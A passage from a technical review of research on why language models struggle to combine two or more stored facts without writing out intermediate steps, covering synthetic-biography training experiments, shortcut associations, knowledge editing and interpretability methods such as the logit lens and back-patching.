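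Karmim and colleagues took their design from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who had used invented biographies to distinguish storing a fact from extracting it. A model may store a biography well enough to repeat it and still fail to answer a question about the person. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models extracted facts reliably only if the training text gave each biography in several wordings, with the facts in different orders. Karmim and colleagues therefore wrote five versions of each biography, and their models learned to answer questions about single facts.

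Each of the 100,000 people has a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a city of work, along with one friend and one enemy. The friend and enemy links allow two-hop questions such as "When was X's friend born?" Karmim and colleagues split the people into two halves and kept each person's friend and enemy in that person's half. The models read biographies of everyone, but additional text only about the *exposed* half. In most runs this additional text made up 70% of each training batch.

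After pretraining, the models were fine-tuned on single and joined questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested on the remaining quarter and the whole unexposed half.

The additional text came in nine varieties. Some were ordinary sentences and others were compact records like those in a database. Text that joined the two facts either named the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") or left it out ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). These are the results for the main model, which has 124 million parameters.

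| Additional text about the exposed half | Joined questions, exposed | Single facts, unexposed | Joined questions, unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of single facts | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge left out | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Records, bridge left out | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Records, bridge named | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| Records, both kinds | 69% | 48% | 1% |
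| Sentences, both kinds | 68% | 79% | 1% |
| Sentences and records, both kinds | 76% | 82% | 1% |
| Everything above | 71% | 80% | 1% |

The often-quoted figures of 97% on single facts and 76% on joined questions come from different runs. In the run that reached 76%, the model recalled 82% of the single facts about unexposed people, probably because the additional text had crowded out some of the biographies. That loss is far too small to explain its 1% score on joined questions about those people. A second set of runs, using an equally small network built like Llama 3, shows this more clearly. With records that left out the bridge, that model recalled 99% of the single facts about unexposed people and answered 77% of the joined questions about exposed people, but only 1% of those about unexposed people.

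### Why naming the bridge entity did not help

Sentences that spell out the bridge entity show the whole chain, but on their own they led to only 2% accuracy, even for exposed people.

When the model has to predict "Ashford" in the sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend, it has already read "Delia Crane", so it can predict the city from her name alone, using a single fact it also learns from her biography. The sentence gives it no practice at getting from Marcus Halloway to Ashford without her name, which the question requires. When the sentence leaves her name out, the model has to produce the city from "Marcus Halloway's friend". Karmim and colleagues similarly explain that text naming the bridge teaches direct associations, while text without it is closer to the test.

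They also suggest that text naming the bridge becomes helpful when combined with text that leaves it out. The evidence for this is weak. In the main model, adding text that names the bridge raised accuracy from 54% to 68% with sentences, but accuracy fell from 71% to 69% with records. In the Llama-style model, accuracy fell from 69% to 58% with sentences and from 77% to 74% with records.

The models could have succeeded by remembering joined statements from pretraining, without ever looking up the friend. The sentence "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" already contains the answer to the joined question. The models hadn't practised answering questions about the exposed people in the test group, but the joined text they read in pretraining covered the whole exposed half, including those people.

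Karmim and colleagues conclude that the additional text probably taught the model associations specific to each person, not a general way of combining facts. Two results support this. In the best run, the model answered 76% of all joined questions about the exposed test group, but only 60% of those whose parts it had both answered correctly. If it were chaining the two facts, the second figure should be higher. Accuracy on three-hop questions, such as one about the birthday of a person's friend's enemy, was about 1% for everyone, including exposed people.

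So the experiment is strong evidence that the models didn't combine facts about unexposed people, and weaker evidence that they combined facts about anyone.

### Which joined examples a model needs

Ye and colleagues provide better evidence on whether models really combine facts, because they tested the model on pairings that had never appeared in training in any form. Their artificial world contains 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. In the main set-up, 95% of the facts also appeared in training questions that joined facts, with about seven such questions for each of those facts.

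The model's success at combining two facts depended on whether the second had served as a second step in training. The model learned facts sooner if they often appeared in that position. Similarly, it could answer three-hop questions only when it had practised every fact after the first in a joined question. A model trained only on joined questions, without ever seeing a fact stated by itself, still learned to answer new pairings, but took longer.

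This exception for the first step appeared when 80% or more of the facts took part in joined questions, but not when the share was 50% or 30%. In the experiment with invented people, exactly half the people were unexposed, and every joined question about them also needed an unpractised fact in the second step. Given Ye and colleagues' results, we would expect a score near zero there. They caution that their findings offer only preliminary guidance about large models, whose knowledge is much richer.

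A model also needs many more examples of combined facts as the chain of facts gets longer. Yao and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on profiles of invented people linked by relations such as "instructor" and "teacher", then on questions that chain these relations, such as the two-hop question "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" In their larger data set, with 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for almost perfect accuracy on new ones. The same number of three-hop questions gave only 2.5% accuracy. To pass 80%, the models needed 200,000 questions for three hops and 2 million for four.

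| Questions needed to pass 80% on new ones | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 10 relations | at most 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 500 people, 20 relations | at most 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

Longer chains of facts take more training examples to learn, mainly because there are more possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 ways to chain two of them and 160,000 ways to chain four. When Yao and colleagues used only one relation for each of the first two steps, the models learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. The chains had as many facts as before, so length alone doesn't explain the need for more examples.

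The models did generalise, however. In the larger data set, each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20, but the number the models needed for training grew only about tenfold, so they were learning from a shrinking share of the possible questions. Models that started with two-hop questions and moved on to longer ones needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, instead of 2 million. Mixing the same easy questions in from the start helped much less.

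### The exposure explanation

These experiments all suggest that a model can use a fact as the second step of a silent chain of reasoning only if training has already made it use that fact in a similar role. Under this *exposure* explanation, reading a plain statement of the fact teaches the model to state it, but not to use it as a second step.

This explanation accounts for most of what Balesni and colleagues found. In their main experiment, the model failed because its training text gave Hay's birth city only as the answer to a direct question. In contrast, Scala and its creator appear in a lot of ordinary text, and predicting some of it probably requires getting from a description of the language to its creator. The new fact about Nadia comes first in the chain, where models can sometimes use unpractised facts. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody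 has checked which facts about Scala were in Llama's pretraining text.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* provides independent support by comparing how much transformers of different sizes could learn. The results fit the hypothesis that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps, but only once if it uses a chain of thought. A second copy takes up capacity, and nothing pushes the model to store one if its training doesn't require it. A later section explains how the network's layers make the first copy insufficient.

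Later work shows that a model can combine facts it has never seen in joined text. This contradicts the strongest version of the explanation, from Karmim and colleagues, who call exposure to joined text in pretraining a necessary condition for combining facts. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an eight-layer model in an artificial world much like Ye and colleagues', with 5% of the facts kept out of all joined questions. They then gave the model each single fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder that moved the relation to the position it would have in the second step of a joined question. The model's accuracy on joined questions about the held-out facts rose from near zero to complete, although the text still contained no such questions.

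Removing parts of this recipe showed which ones mattered. The model failed when only the unexposed facts appeared in the new format. Without the joined training questions, it failed on every joined question, including those about exposed facts. It apparently needs joined practice on some facts, along with a format that exposed and unexposed facts share. So a fact needn't appear in joined text itself, but it must appear in a form that resembles its use there. These results come from an eight-layer model with a vocabulary of artificial symbols, and ordinary prose has no obvious equivalent of the placeholder.

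In another artificial setting, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) made a simpler change that worked. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, they added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, and models could then combine facts they had learned separately, without any joined examples. The same change didn't work in Venuto and Venuto's more complex setting. Venuto and Venuto say that Lin, Chen and Xu attribute the effect to a direct route from the question to the answer, not to two genuine steps. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the training method so that the model could reuse the same internal machinery for different forms of input, which substantially improved accuracy on unpractised second steps.

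Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the mixed condition with larger models on 1,380 questions. Llama 3 8B got 17% after ordinary fine-tuning, close to the original result. Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls the model's internal state for a phrase like "the bridge where Zara works" toward its state when it reads the bridge's name. Accuracy rose to 49%, against a ceiling of 67% when the question names the real entity directly. For Qwen 2.5 7B it rose from 11% to 41%. The training used no joined questions, which shows that a newly learned *first* fact doesn't need joined practice either. However, all the second facts were real, so Shi didn't test whether an invented fact could serve as the second step.

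Another experiment in the same work suggests that joined text is not a reliable fix. Shi changed facts that models already knew, for example a person's citizenship, and then asked for the head of state of the person's country. One established method adds practice text, written by another language model, that uses each new fact in chains with other facts. On these questions it did no better than plain fine-tuning, with accuracies of 27 to 34% compared with 30% for plain fine-tuning. It did better only on questions whose answers were already in the practice text, as with Karmim and colleagues' models.

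### What success on real facts adds

Models combine real facts silently fairly often, which they should almost never do if ordinary text joined facts as rarely as the training text did for the unexposed half of the invented people. Shi found that, before any fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 51 to 55% of two-hop questions about real facts, and one with 14 billion answered 61%. Some of these answers may come from memorised associations, since the questions concern well-known people and countries.

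The exposure explanation can accommodate this, because real entities appear in many kinds of sentence. Text about a country mentions its capital, president and language, often without repeating the country's name, and ordinary phrases such as "the capital of her home country" provide joined examples. Years rarely appear in text that way. This might be why the best models in the SOCRATES tests did much better on questions linked by a country than on those linked by a year, although nobody has tested this directly.

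But an explanation that fits both success and failure is hard to refute without access to the training text. The clearest failures also come from small models trained on artificial text. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also failed to combine separately learned facts, but it learned them by fine-tuning. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also have contributed to the failure, since GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini even when the models wrote out their steps.

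The growth in data that Yao and colleagues measured implies that accuracy without written steps should drop steeply with each hop, because writers produce many sentences that join two facts, few that join three and hardly any that join four. Consistent with this, the large open models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered a far smaller share of questions with four or more hops than of those with two. Some models from 2026 combine several facts without writing out any steps, and a later section covers how much of that comes from extra internal computation.

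## When the model answers directly and skips the intermediate step

A model can answer "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?" without knowing who runs Twitter. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, counted how often the first and last entities of such questions appear together in Wikipedia. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appear together about 35,000 times. "Fanta" and "Atlanta", where Fanta's manufacturer is based, appear together about 26,000 times. A model trained on such text could associate each pair directly.

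This suggests a first explanation for the failure to combine facts, which is that the model answers many joined questions without looking up the bridge entity. That works when the question's entity and the answer are a familiar pairing. When they aren't, the model has no association to use and, on this account, no other method. An example is a question about the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country, because his name and the expected answer, Donald Trump, never appear together in Wikipedia. Question sets such as SOCRATES leave out familiar pairings because a model can answer those without combining facts. Ju and colleagues checked 3,000 chains of facts and found that the first and last entities appeared together at least once in more than two thirds of them.

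### Looking for the bridge entity inside the network

If a model skips the intermediate step, the bridge entity shouldn't show up in its internal states. One way to check is the *logit lens*, which takes the conversion that normally turns the last layer's state into next-token probabilities and applies it to states from earlier layers. This ranks the words that each state most resembles. Suppose a model is asked what year the director of the film *Cape Fear* was born, and it answers 1942. If "Martin" ranks near the top in the middle layers and "1942" only later, the model probably retrieved Martin Scorsese on the way.

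Khandelwal and Pavlick used this method on 18 two-step tasks. Twelve involve words or facts, such as finding a word's opposite and translating that into Spanish, or finding a landmark's country and then that country's capital. The others involve arithmetic, spelling and colours, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompt contained ten solved examples followed by a new input, with no description of the task.

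The compositionality gap is the share of joined questions a model gets wrong even though it answers their parts correctly. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task. Across tasks, the model's accuracy on the parts was uncorrelated with its accuracy on the whole.

A comparison of more models used four of the tasks, with 100 questions each. The gap fell from 72% to 39% across the Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the OLMo 2 models, it fell from 74% with 1 billion parameters to 49% with 32 billion. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters did as well as the instruction-trained one with 405 billion.

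Models that reason in writing before they answer had smaller gaps. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation that could write up to 2,000 tokens first. For DeepSeek's models, the gap fell only from 41% to 31%. OpenAI hasn't published how its two models differ, so the written steps may not account for the whole improvement.

These figures probably overstate the problem in large models, because a model could also fail by misunderstanding the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to closing it.

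### Two kinds of processing

They then scored how visible the intermediate answer was in the questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. The score is 1 divided by the intermediate answer's best rank in any layer, so it is 1 if that answer ranks first in some layer and 0.1 if its best rank is tenth.

The scores fell into two groups, with 82% of questions scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The English opposite nearly always appeared first when the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, but the director almost never appeared when it went from a film to the director's birth year. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first kind of processing *compositional* and the second *direct*. Even similar tasks can differ in this way. When one task required adding 10 before doubling and another required adding 100, intermediate results were visible in only one of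 them.

The logit lens can miss an intermediate answer that the network stores in a form unlike the word itself, and it can detect one that the network never uses. As a check, Khandelwal and Pavlick used *activation patching*, which replaces an internal state with one from another run to see whether the answer changes. They took a state from a run on a different word, at the point where that word's opposite was most visible, and inserted it into the Spanish task. The original answer dropped sharply, and the Spanish for the other word's opposite rose. The effects were smaller in tasks about companies and their products, but again larger for questions with a visible intermediate answer than for those without.

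Which kind of processing a model uses seems to depend on how it represents words. The list of numbers that stands for an input token can be thought of as a point in space, and the model has another such point for each possible output token. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single shift that works for every example:

output point of the answer ≈ input point of the question + shift

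The shift was fitted on 100 examples and tested on the rest. The better it worked for a task, the less visible the intermediate answer was. The quality of the shift accounted for about 65% of the variation in visibility between tasks (r² = 0.65), although only 12 tasks had enough correct answers to include. Four other models gave r² values between 0.61 and 0.75. With a different method of reading the internal states, r² for the first model was only 0.30.

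If a single shift takes films to birth years, the model can treat "birth year of the director of" as one relation. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models handle in one step whatever pretraining has represented well, and combine steps for the rest. Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. Birth years probably lie close together in the output space, so one shift could land near all of them.

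### Direct answers are often right

Khandelwal and Pavlick found only a weak relation between a model's accuracy on a task and how visible its intermediate answers were, with an r² of 0.22 in one model and 0.08 to 0.45 in four others. We would expect a stronger relation if skipping the intermediate step caused the failures. The first model answered many questions correctly with no trace of the intermediate answer. It also failed many where the intermediate answer was clearly visible, so finding that answer isn't enough.

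That doesn't refute the first explanation, which is about new pairings. The 18 tasks mostly use well-known facts, and Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't test whether the direct route fails when the pairing is unfamiliar. In the SOCRATES tests, which remove familiar pairings, a visible bridge entity was associated with success. A direct answer also doesn't have to come from a memorised pair, because a shift that works for films the researchers didn't use to fit it is closer to a general rule than to a stored link, such as one between Twitter and the United States.

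### Comparing two things the model knows about

Models also take shortcuts on questions that need two facts but have no bridge entity, such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters such questions. The questions covered ten attributes, including the heights of buildings, the populations of cities and the hotness of peppers. The researchers also asked each model for the underlying numbers, to work out which answer its own numbers implied.

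Those implied answers were right much more often than the answers the models gave. The smallest models were barely better than chance at comparing. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B recalled the numbers better than some much larger models but were worse at comparing them, so missing knowledge can't explain their errors.

Lehmann and colleagues identified three surface cues that influenced the choice:

- the order in which the question names the two things;
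- how popular each one is, measured by page views;
- how closely its name is associated with words like "longest" or "shortest".

These cues often point to the right answer, since people tend to read about Mount Everest because it is the tallest mountain. To separate them, Lehmann and colleagues selected questions in which each cue favoured the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers. They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

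risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer ÷ accuracy when it doesn't

A ratio of 1 means the cue has no effect. Of the three cues, order had the largest effect in every model. Its ratio was almost 2 for the smallest Qwen3 model, which was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. For most small and medium-sized models, order mattered more than the model's own numbers. Those numbers had more influence in larger models, with a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest.

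A simple statistical formula that used only the surface cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. For larger models, the numbers predicted the choices better, though the formula still came close.

The largest models mostly followed their own numerical estimates when the two values were far apart and the estimates were accurate and stable. The smallest models made little or no such distinction. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose strategically between knowledge and shortcuts. But the same pattern could appear without any choice of strategy if a model compares two rough internal estimates, because noise would usually hide a small difference but not a large one.

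When the Qwen3 models could reason in writing before answering, their accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and their answers agreed with their own numbers more often by nearly the same amount. Agreement still stayed well below the nearly 100% that looking up two numbers and comparing them should produce. In many of the written traces that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model appeared to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. In others, it recalled different numbers from those it gave when asked directly.

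### Changing one fact to see whether the answer follows

Lehmann and colleagues didn't test whether changing a model's stored numbers would change its comparisons. Others have run that kind of test on joined questions using *knowledge editing*, which changes particular facts in a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

The question set *MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers to joined questions that depend on that fact. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model's answer to who is married to the prime minister should change too. With the editing methods of the time, models recalled the new facts accurately but mostly failed the joined questions.

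Ju and colleagues examined how language models fail to combine facts. Suppose a model has learned that the next Olympic Games are in Japan, and an edit changes the location to France. When asked which continent will host the Games, a model that combines facts should answer Europe, while one with a direct link from the Games to Asia will still answer Asia. The researchers edited two older models, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, with three methods and asked each question that required combining facts in three wordings.

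In 15 to 24% of cases, depending on the model and method, the model gave the old answer to at least one wording of the question even though each individual fact had been changed successfully. These cases tended to involve entities that often appear together in Wikipedia, as the shortcut explanation predicts. But in 39 to 58% of cases the model gave some other wrong answer, which a memorised link doesn't explain.

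Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. For pairs that appear together more than ten times, they found the units in the network that contributed most to the joined answer and set them to zero. Old answers became less common for both models and all three methods, in one case falling from 31% to 21%. But the share of cases with at least one correct answer changed by between −1.2 and +2.7 percentage points, so blocking the shortcut rarely uncovered a working two-step route.

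Fine-tuning on a new fact has a similar weakness. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) separated questions whose answer appears in the new sentence from those where the model has to work it out. Fine-tuning a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters raised accuracy on the first kind from 11.6% to 76.0%, but accuracy on the second kind fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. With the sentence in the prompt instead, the model got 22.4% of the second kind right. This may be close to its limit, because many of the questions depend on facts it never learned, such as the names of Keir Starmer's siblings.

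### Newer models and better editing

Two later groups repeated the test on newer models. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, fine-tuned models on small tasks that require using the new fact. If the new fact is that someone is a Japanese citizen, one task has the model read that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then give the page that mentions the person's country.

In *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) put each new fact in a short passage. The model being edited writes its own text about the subject. When it is about to miss the new fact, a copy of the original model, which has the passage in its prompt, supplies the next token.

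The second group used a cleaned version of *MQuAKE* because, in the original, edits meant for one case can make the expected answer to another wrong. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that this happens in 998 of the 3,000 commonly used cases when a researcher makes all the edits at once.

| Model and method | Single facts right | Joined questions right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before editing | 79.0% | 27.0% | Yao, Fang and colleagues |
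| Llama 3 8B, edit to one layer (ROME) | 86.8% | 17.6% | Yao, Fang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B, practice tasks | 90.6% | 57.3% | Yao, Fang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on passages (COIN) | 75.7% | 12.0% | Liu, Dong and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuning of added weights | 73.3% | 32.0% | Liu, Dong and colleagues |
| The same, with the correcting copy | 83.2% | 54.7% | Liu, Dong and colleagues |

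Unstable recall can't explain the worst of these results. If the Llama 3.1 model recalled each new fact 75.7% of the time, independently of the others, and every question that combined facts needed four of them, it should still answer 33% of those questions correctly, compared with the 12% it did answer correctly.

The first row shows that Llama 3 8B answered only 27% of the joined questions correctly before any edit, presumably according to the original facts. The weakness was therefore already there, and the drop from 27% to 17.6% after the ROME edit is much smaller than the gap between 86.8% and 17.6%. Model size also helps. With plain fine-tuning of added weights, Yao, Fang and colleagues got 27.6% of joined questions right with the 8-billion-parameter model and 53.2% with a 70-billion-parameter model.

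### An old answer isn't proof of a shortcut

In one of Liu, Dong and colleagues' test cases, the edits make Louis XV a follower of Christian Science and Ibn Saud its founder. The question is who founded the religion that Louis XV practised. One edited model replied that Louis XV was a Roman Catholic and that people traditionally regard Saint Peter as the founder of Catholicism. This answer is out of date because the model used the old fact about the king's religion, but the model did go through an intermediate step. Another model correctly named the bridge entity, Christian Science, but got the second fact wrong, inventing a founder called "the Parisian mystic Madame de Valois".

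A model can give the old answer because the edit doesn't take effect at the point where the network needs the fact. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* by editing different layers of GPT-J with ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the subject's internal state produces the new answer.

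When the edited fact was the first hop, GPT-J answered 28.3% of the joined questions correctly with the edit in layer 5 and 3.3% with it in layer 20. Much of this drop is unrelated to combining facts, since accuracy on the edited fact alone also fell, from 92.5% to 31.7%. When the edited fact was the second hop, moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 cut accuracy on the fact alone from 79.7% to 28.1%, but accuracy on joined questions rose from 3.9% to 10.0%. A memorised link between the first and last entities wouldn't explain why the model got better at using the fact as a second step while getting worse at stating it.

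He, Chen and colleagues then wrote the same fact into six layers at once, and accuracy on joined questions with a second-hop edit rose to 39.8%. Some of that gain is probably spurious, because the heavily edited model tended to give the new answer to any question, and after a second-hop edit the new answer is also the correct answer to the joined question. The model's accuracy on first-hop questions, which the edit should not have affected, fell to 50.1%, from 74.9% with a single edit in layer 5.

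## Why the second fact is hard to look up inside the network

The edits to GPT-J suggest that where a fact is stored in the network determines which questions it can help answer. This points to a second explanation for the failure to combine facts. The network uses some of its layers to find the bridge entity and can't go back to them, so the second fact has to be available in the layers after them.

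### Swapping Texas for California

The two-step route does work for at least some questions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have memorised the link, since Dallas and Austin often appear together in text.

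Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers with 30 million units that are easier to interpret, which they call *features*. On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The features for Texas and "capital" together then activated features that push the model to produce "Austin".

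That finding describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named the capitals of other states. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represent California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain.

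The swap is a refined form of activation patching, which most of the experiments below also use. In the basic method, a researcher runs the model on two questions, copies the state at one layer and position from the second run into the same place in the first, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes to that of the second question, the copied state carried the information that decided it.

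Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so even here it didn't rely on the bridge entity alone. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The Dallas case shows that a commercial model can look up a second fact from an internal state, but not how often it does.

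### Larger models got better at the first hop only

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens, using 45,595 joined prompts of 52 types and LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their test of the first hop, described earlier, checks whether changing the song in the prompt moves the internal state toward Stevie Wonder's name. At the best layer, it did for 71% of prompts in the smallest model, 72% in the middle one and 78% in the largest. When they changed the relation instead, for example from "a plagiarist of" to "the singer of", the figures were 63%, 64% and 76%.

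To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the state at the end of the phrase slightly in the direction that makes Stevie Wonder's name more likely. If the model uses the name to look up his mother, its predictions for the joined prompt should then become more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". That happened for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest, against 50% by chance. Both tests succeeded for 46% of prompts in the smallest model, against 25% by chance, and this figure didn't rise with size either.

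The second test records only whether the predictions moved in the right direction, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Each test looks at one layer at a time and at the first token of the name, so Yang and colleagues think they may have underestimated the models.

The averages combine types of prompt with very different results. For prompts that ask for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the second-hop test succeeded 82 to 89% of the time in all three models. The bridge entity in these prompts is a country, which is also the kind of link that the best models handled well in the SOCRATES tests.

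Yang and colleagues suggested that the compositionality gap might have stayed near 40% at every size of GPT-3 because the second hop doesn't improve as models grow. But the gap shrank with size in the later Llama 3 models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested, so the pattern in LLaMA-2 doesn't hold for every model family.

### Copying a late state back to an early layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which models fail to combine two facts. They tested six models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To screen out shortcuts, they dropped a prompt if the model gave the right answer to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the prompts a model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering each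 part correctly on its own.

The study used a method called Patchscopes to identify which entity a state represents. The method inserts the state at the end of a separate prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and lets the model continue. If the model goes on to describe John Lennon, the state encodes him. Patchscopes can reveal an entity in early layers, where the logit lens often shows nothing.

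To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine," a model must first identify the bridge entity, John Lennon. On questions of this kind, the bridge entity could be read from the model's internal state at the position corresponding to "Imagine" in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in the early layers. The final answer, here Yoko Ono, appeared later, in the middle and upper layers, at the last word of the prompt. In between, attention moved information from the first position to the second. Biran and colleagues proposed that the model fails the combined question when the bridge entity reaches layers that no longer hold the second fact, in this case who Lennon's spouse was.

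*Hopping Too Late* tested this with *back-patching*, which sends a state from a later layer through the earlier layers again. The method saves the state at one position in a later layer, runs the same prompt again, and puts that state into the same position in an earlier layer. The network then continues as usual. Back-patching corrected 32 to 66% of the failures.

| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable, question answered (average layer) | Bridge first readable, question failed (average layer) | Failures repaired at the end of "Imagine" | Failures repaired at the last word |
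|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

These percentages are upper bounds, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer. A network with 32 layers has nearly 500 such combinations, and one with 80 layers has more than 3,000. With that many attempts, some right answers will come from luck, and nobody could know in advance which combination to use. Back-patching also kept all the previously correct answers correct, but a question passed this test if just one combination left its answer correct.

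The successes had a pattern that luck alone probably doesn't explain. When Biran and colleagues patched the last word in LLaMA 2 13B, the combinations that worked mostly copied a state from the upper layers into the lower ones. There is no obvious reason a random disturbance would favour that direction.

The evidence for the "too late" in the title is weaker. Biran and colleagues say that models generally find the bridge entity at higher layers when they fail. On average, the delay is three layers for LLaMA 3 8B, about two for the 70-billion-parameter model and about one for Pythia 12B. It is negligible for LLaMA 2 7B, and the other two models find the bridge entity slightly earlier when they fail.

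Back-patching also leaves two possible explanations for the model's original failure. A state moved back to layer 5 can use facts stored in the lower layers, but it also passes through more layers in total. The upper layers might have lacked the second fact, or the model might have had too few layers left to finish the computation. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by training small models from scratch, because they then control which facts appear in which kind of question.

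### Storing each fact twice

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, devised the artificial world that Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues later used. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the facts and on joined questions about 95% of them. After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised its training data, but its accuracy on new pairings had never exceeded 9%. After roughly fifty times as many steps, that accuracy was almost perfect, a long-delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. On questions built from the other 5% of facts, which the model had seen only as plain statements, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

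Wang and colleagues used activation patching across layers and positions to find what had changed. After grokking, the layers below layer 5 retrieved the bridge entity and stored it at the position of the first relation, while the second relation stayed at its own position. The layers above layer 5 combined the two and produced the answer. Early in training, replacing the bridge state hardly affected the answer, which suggests that the model was still recalling memorised answers to the combined questions. Replacing it had a steadily larger effect as accuracy on new pairings rose.

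Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the model has to store. In the version with 7.2 joined questions for each practised fact, a model that memorises everything has to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 joined answers. A model that chains facts stores at most 80,000 items, the 40,000 facts in its lower layers and a second copy in its upper layers. Training usually includes a mild pressure toward small weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores fewer items. When Wang and colleagues strengthened that pressure, grokking came sooner. It also came sooner with more joined questions per fact, and with 18 per fact the model reached 96.7% on new pairings before it had finished memorising. Enlarging the whole data set at a fixed ratio made no difference.

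The same account explains the zero. The upper layers store a second copy of a fact only if training questions have required it there. Wang and colleagues confirmed that layer 5 held the right bridge entity and second relation for the unpractised facts, just as it did for the others. It held Stevie Wonder and "mother of", but nothing above that layer connected them to Lula. A lack of layers can't be the problem, since the same upper layers succeed with practised facts.

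A second task supports this reading. The model had to compare two entities, for example by age, which also takes two facts, and it succeeded even on facts it had never practised in comparisons. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once and the upper layers only have to compare the results. One copy of each fact is therefore enough. At least in these small models, the trouble comes from having to find one fact before looking up the other, not from needing two facts.

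If a fact has to exist in two places, it should also take up twice the space. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose tested this by measuring how much networks of different sizes could hold. They invented up to 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people (such as "mother" or "boss") and 4 further properties, which makes 21 facts per person. A model could answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" in three ways, with different costs:

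- It could memorise every joined answer separately, which takes 17 × 21 = 357 answers per person.
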